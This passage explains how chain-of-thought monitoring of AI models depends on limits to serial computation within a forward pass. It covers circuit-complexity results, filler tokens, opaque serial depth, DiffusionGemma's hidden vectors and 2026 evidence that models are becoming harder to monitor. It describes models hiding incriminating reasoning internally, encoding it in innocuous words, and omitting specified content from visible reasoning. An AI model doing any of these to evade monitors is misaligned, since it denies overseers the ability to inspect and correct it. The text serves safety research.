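The model in the last section that identified a country in layer 18 could not look up the country's capital, because it stored capitals in layers 5 to 15. It could do so if it wrote the country's name first, because the next forward pass would process the name through every layer. A standard transformer has no other way to send information from a later layer back to an earlier one. Attention carries vectors to later positions, but each layer reads only the output of the layer below it.

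Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base a safety argument on the limited number of sequential steps a model can do in a single pass. A longer calculation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, has to go partly through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. People can normally read this text because the model learned to write from human writing. So if the most serious misbehaviour takes long planning, software that monitors the chain of thought has a chance of catching it.

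Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could do internally. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a weaker basis for monitoring, because later training could remove the habit. The stronger part of their argument uses a limit to rule out any mechanism that does a long serial calculation entirely within one pass. How strong that part is depends on how long a calculation can fit in one pass.

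Neuroscience has an older argument of this kind. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people carry out complex behaviours in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain therefore has time for only about 100 steps in a row. This ruled out explanations of these behaviours that require thousands of consecutive steps and favoured massively parallel explanations, but it did not show which parallel algorithm the brain uses.

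### What written steps add

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect theorems on how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps. The table gives the results for transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision. The rows for linear and polynomial numbers of steps assume average-hard attention.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
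| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can compute |

The second row shows that a little writing may add nothing in this sense. With two possible tokens, there are only 1,024 possible ten-token texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and select the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written next. If the vocabulary is fixed and the number of steps is logarithmic in the input length, the number of possible texts grows only polynomially, so the circuit stays small enough for TC0.

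A transformer can solve the five-object word problem in a linear number of steps by writing down the current order after each reshuffling. Each step needs only the previous order and the next permutation.

For the row on polynomial time, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. Each token the transformer writes records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer stores no copy of the tape, so it has to compute the current cell's contents from these tokens. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes "a" and moves right, writes "b" and moves right, then writes "c" and moves left. The moves add up to 1, so it is now at cell 1. It was last there at its second step, when it wrote "b", so it reads "b". Attention can add up the moves and then find the latest step at the same cell.

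These constructions show that written steps are enough. The claim that they are necessary depends on the TC0 limit and on the conjecture that TC0 is not equal to P. If the two were equal, a transformer without written steps might be able to solve the same problems.

### What filler tokens add

A model can also receive filler tokens, which have no content, such as a row of dots. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that these tokens expand what such transformers can compute. At constant precision and with a width that grows with log n, transformers without filler can compute only some of the functions in AC0, but with a polynomial number of filler tokens they can compute all of them. At log precision, filler lets them compute every function in TC0.

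In London and Kanade's construction, each filler token stands for one gate of a circuit or one wire between gates, and the position vectors encode how the circuit is connected. Two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. The first copies values along the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. More filler therefore allows a wider circuit, but the number of transformer layers still sets its depth. They also proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that filler can't fully replace layers. At constant precision, for any number of layers, there is a problem that some deeper network can solve but that no network with that many layers can solve with any polynomial amount of filler.

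In their experiments, two-layer transformers in which positions attend only backwards learned parity with filler but seemed unable to learn it without filler. A possible reason is that filler comes after the whole input, so every filler position has access to the total number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak's parity construction needs many positions with access to this total, but with backward-only attention and no filler, only the end of the input has it.

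Filler tokens have had mixed results in language models. According to London and Kanade's summary, Goyal and others trained a model from the start to use up to 50 filler tokens, and its scores improved on commonsense and mathematics questions. Lanham and others replaced written reasoning with dots in models without such training, and accuracy was lower than with the real reasoning. The models in the last section that improved after a count from 1 to 300 were also given a kind of filler. Filler gives a monitor no information, so any gain from it comes from computation that the monitor can't read, and this computation can only be parallel.

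### Counting operations between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much serial computation fits into one pass of a particular model. A result about growth with input length doesn't show this. Counting layers is not enough either, because architectures differ in what counts as a layer and in how much each layer does.

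A neural network can be treated as a circuit in which each gate does one elementary operation. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path. The depth of the network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function with a number of gates polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit on size, a circuit could look up every answer in a huge table, and every network would count as shallow.

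The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the input and every written token. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass, however much text it writes.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network's own operations form one such circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how to count depth using a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

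- **First hidden layer:** one multiplication and one ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** one multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four numbers in pairs, and one ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- **Output:** one multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. All four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so widening a layer adds depth only by making the sums longer.

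For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the same method gives a bound of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Input length affects the bound even less. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds 20 operations.

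### Recurrent networks and hidden vectors

Other architectures can have far longer unreadable paths. In a recurrent network, information can move up a layer or along to the next token without passing through text, so a path can be as long as the input. Some experimental models, such as COCONUT from 2024, feed their final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Such a vector can carry about 4,000 times as much information as a token, by the bit counts used earlier.

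The table applies Brown-Cohen and colleagues' growth rates to a model with 50 layers (L), width 4,096 (D) and 131,072 tokens (T). The rates leave out constant factors, so the numbers can be compared only with one another.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L(log T + log D) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | About 1.6 million |
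| Transformer that reasons through 1,000 hidden vectors | 1,000 × L(log T + log D) | 1.45 million |
| Model with a lasting, unreadable memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D | – |

The figure for recurrent networks is too high for linear ones such as Mamba and DeltaNet. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that these two have an equivalent parallel form, even if they run one token at a time in practice. The definition uses the shallowest circuit, so the relevant depth is that of the associative scan, which needs 17 rounds for 131,072 tokens. DeltaNet needs somewhat more depth than Mamba, but both are only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

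Linearity makes linear recurrent networks quick to train, but it also limits how much serial reasoning they can do without writing it down. Designs that restore the non-linear function, such as M²RNN, remove this limit but can't use the parallel scan that speeds up training.

Sheffield and colleagues let the circuit round differently from the network, as long as this doesn't materially change the outputs. A DeltaNet that computed parity with the rounding cycle described earlier could give different answers if evaluated with a scan, so the lower figure might not apply to it.

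### Who decides what is readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point does. One is to test whether people can use the information there to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training optimised that point to do, since a model that learned to imitate human text there will probably use words with their usual meanings. Researchers using these two approaches have reached opposite conclusions about Google's DiffusionGemma.

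DiffusionGemma writes 256 tokens at a time. It starts with random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current draft and, for every position, an average of the possible tokens' representations, weighted by their probabilities. This average can carry information about several candidate tokens for a position, while the draft contains only one.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's depth for both readable and unreadable intermediate steps. If the steps are unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 of them and the bound is 608,016 operations. This is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which Google adapted DiffusionGemma. If the steps are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16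 steps, so the larger bound would normally be about a third as high.

To find out which figure to use, the team reduced each vector to its eight most probable tokens, or to those with a probability of at least 3%. Neither change lowered performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Across 800 user prompts, the tokens that passed the 3% threshold were mostly the word that finally appeared at that position, a similar word, or one that ended up nearby. Many of the top eight were meaningless, because late in the process the model often gave nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven were arbitrary. Monitors also did about equally well on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

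This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on much hidden information between steps, at least on these tests. But the team preserved the exact probabilities of the tokens they kept, which someone reading only the words would not have. And a readable series of drafts doesn't necessarily explain how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues found cases where the model did not reason in the order of the text, since later words can influence earlier ones. They also warn that different training, such as heavy reinforcement learning (which rewards good final results), could make the vectors much harder to read.

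Sheffield and colleagues instead propose using the training process to decide which points in the computation count as readable. A point counts if it meets three conditions.

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output at that point, which may include code or images as well as text.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output there, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens.
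- Developers have not modified the model to treat the output as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal activations.

They add that training must not send gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) back through the output, because this could give the output a meaning nobody intended.

Under these rules, DiffusionGemma's vectors count as unreadable and its depth is high, while diffusion models that pass on only tokens, such as LLaDA and Dream, stay close to ordinary models. Sheffield and colleagues consider the tests on DiffusionGemma worthwhile but expect such methods to work less well as models grow. The current evidence on DiffusionGemma favours the lower figure.

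The main advantage of their rule is that a developer can apply it before training a model. To allow this, the rule counts text as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it. A low score therefore means that the model must use text for long reasoning, but people may not be able to follow that text.

Reasoning in hidden vectors does not always defeat a monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint, comparing written reasoning with hidden-vector reasoning on mathematics and question answering. Detection depended more on the kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. But detecting reliance on a hint is much narrower than following a long plan, so this result doesn't show that hidden reasoning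 is safe to allow.

### From a ceiling on depth to a need for writing

Unlike the circuit-class limits, opaque serial depth applies to a particular model at the input lengths people use, and the bound itself doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The model with 27 billion parameters can't perform more than 11,662 of these operations in series between two written tokens, so any hypothesis that requires a longer chain between them is wrong.

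But the calculated depth is only an upper bound, and the true minimum may be far lower, so comparisons between models can mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its weights for each token, and took this as a sign that such models are shallower than ordinary ones. That model had only 28 layers, which probably explains much of the result. The same calculator gives 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B but only 13,750 for the ordinary Gemma 4 31B. Sheffield and colleagues report a similar problem with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high calculated depth comes from long series of tiny operations that make up very little of its computation. They consider this a flaw in the definition.

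A ceiling of several thousand operations also leaves plenty of room for unwritten reasoning. A neuron that sums 4,096 inputs uses 14 of these elementary operations in series: one multiplication, 12 rounds of addition and one activation function. So 11,662 operations are roughly equivalent to 830 neurons firing one after another. Feldman and Ballard argued that about 100 such steps are enough for an entire complex behaviour. Artificial neurons aren't equivalent to biological ones, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that one forward pass is too short for reasoning.

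To show that a model must write something down, we would also need to prove that the task requires more serial steps than the ceiling allows. Complexity theorists have no such proof for any task a language model is likely to face. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, where each action has partly random results. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit family solves this problem in general. But that result is about how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't show how large a problem must be before 11,662 operations are too few.

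Many tasks that look serial have parallel shortcuts, such as the pairwise methods for reshufflings and pointers. These shortcuts allow more reasoning to fit into a pass than the number of steps suggests. But a model may never learn them in training, in which case it still has to write its reasoning down.

The bound also doesn't measure how well a model uses its depth. Some developers train models to do several written steps in a single pass, as in the earlier experiment where a four-layer transformer learned to compute parity without writing out its steps. This training leaves opaque serial depth unchanged, but the model does more within the same limit.

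A model that has to write to complete a task can still leave some of its reasoning unwritten. A few tokens may be enough to carry the necessary intermediate results, and the model can perform another few thousand operations between each token and the next. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning and keep the incriminating part internal, or use words as a code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only by writing out their reasoning. This supports the claim that necessary reasoning is usually readable, though only for the models of that time.

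### Late-2026 evidence

Frontier models can now do much more without visible reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, summarises its tests and concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

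According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

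In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing when pretraining gives them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some architectural changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without writing.

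Depth alone doesn't explain these findings well, since a model's perplexity can improve while the number of operations in its longest path stays the same. OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth, quoted in the last section, also suggests that the ceiling has not risen enormously. Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models is possible, and that a deeper architecture may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. But much of the improvement probably comes from better use of the available depth, through more parallel methods, more recalled knowledge, or both. If so, fewer tasks will require a model to write out its reasoning even when developers keep depth fixed, as Korbak and colleagues expected.

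The 40-minute problems also show that human working time is a poor measure of the depth a problem requires. At five milliseconds per neural step, a student's brain has time for about 480,000 sequential steps in 40 minutes. A single pass as deep as the largest Gemma 3 model's has the equivalent of about 830 steps.
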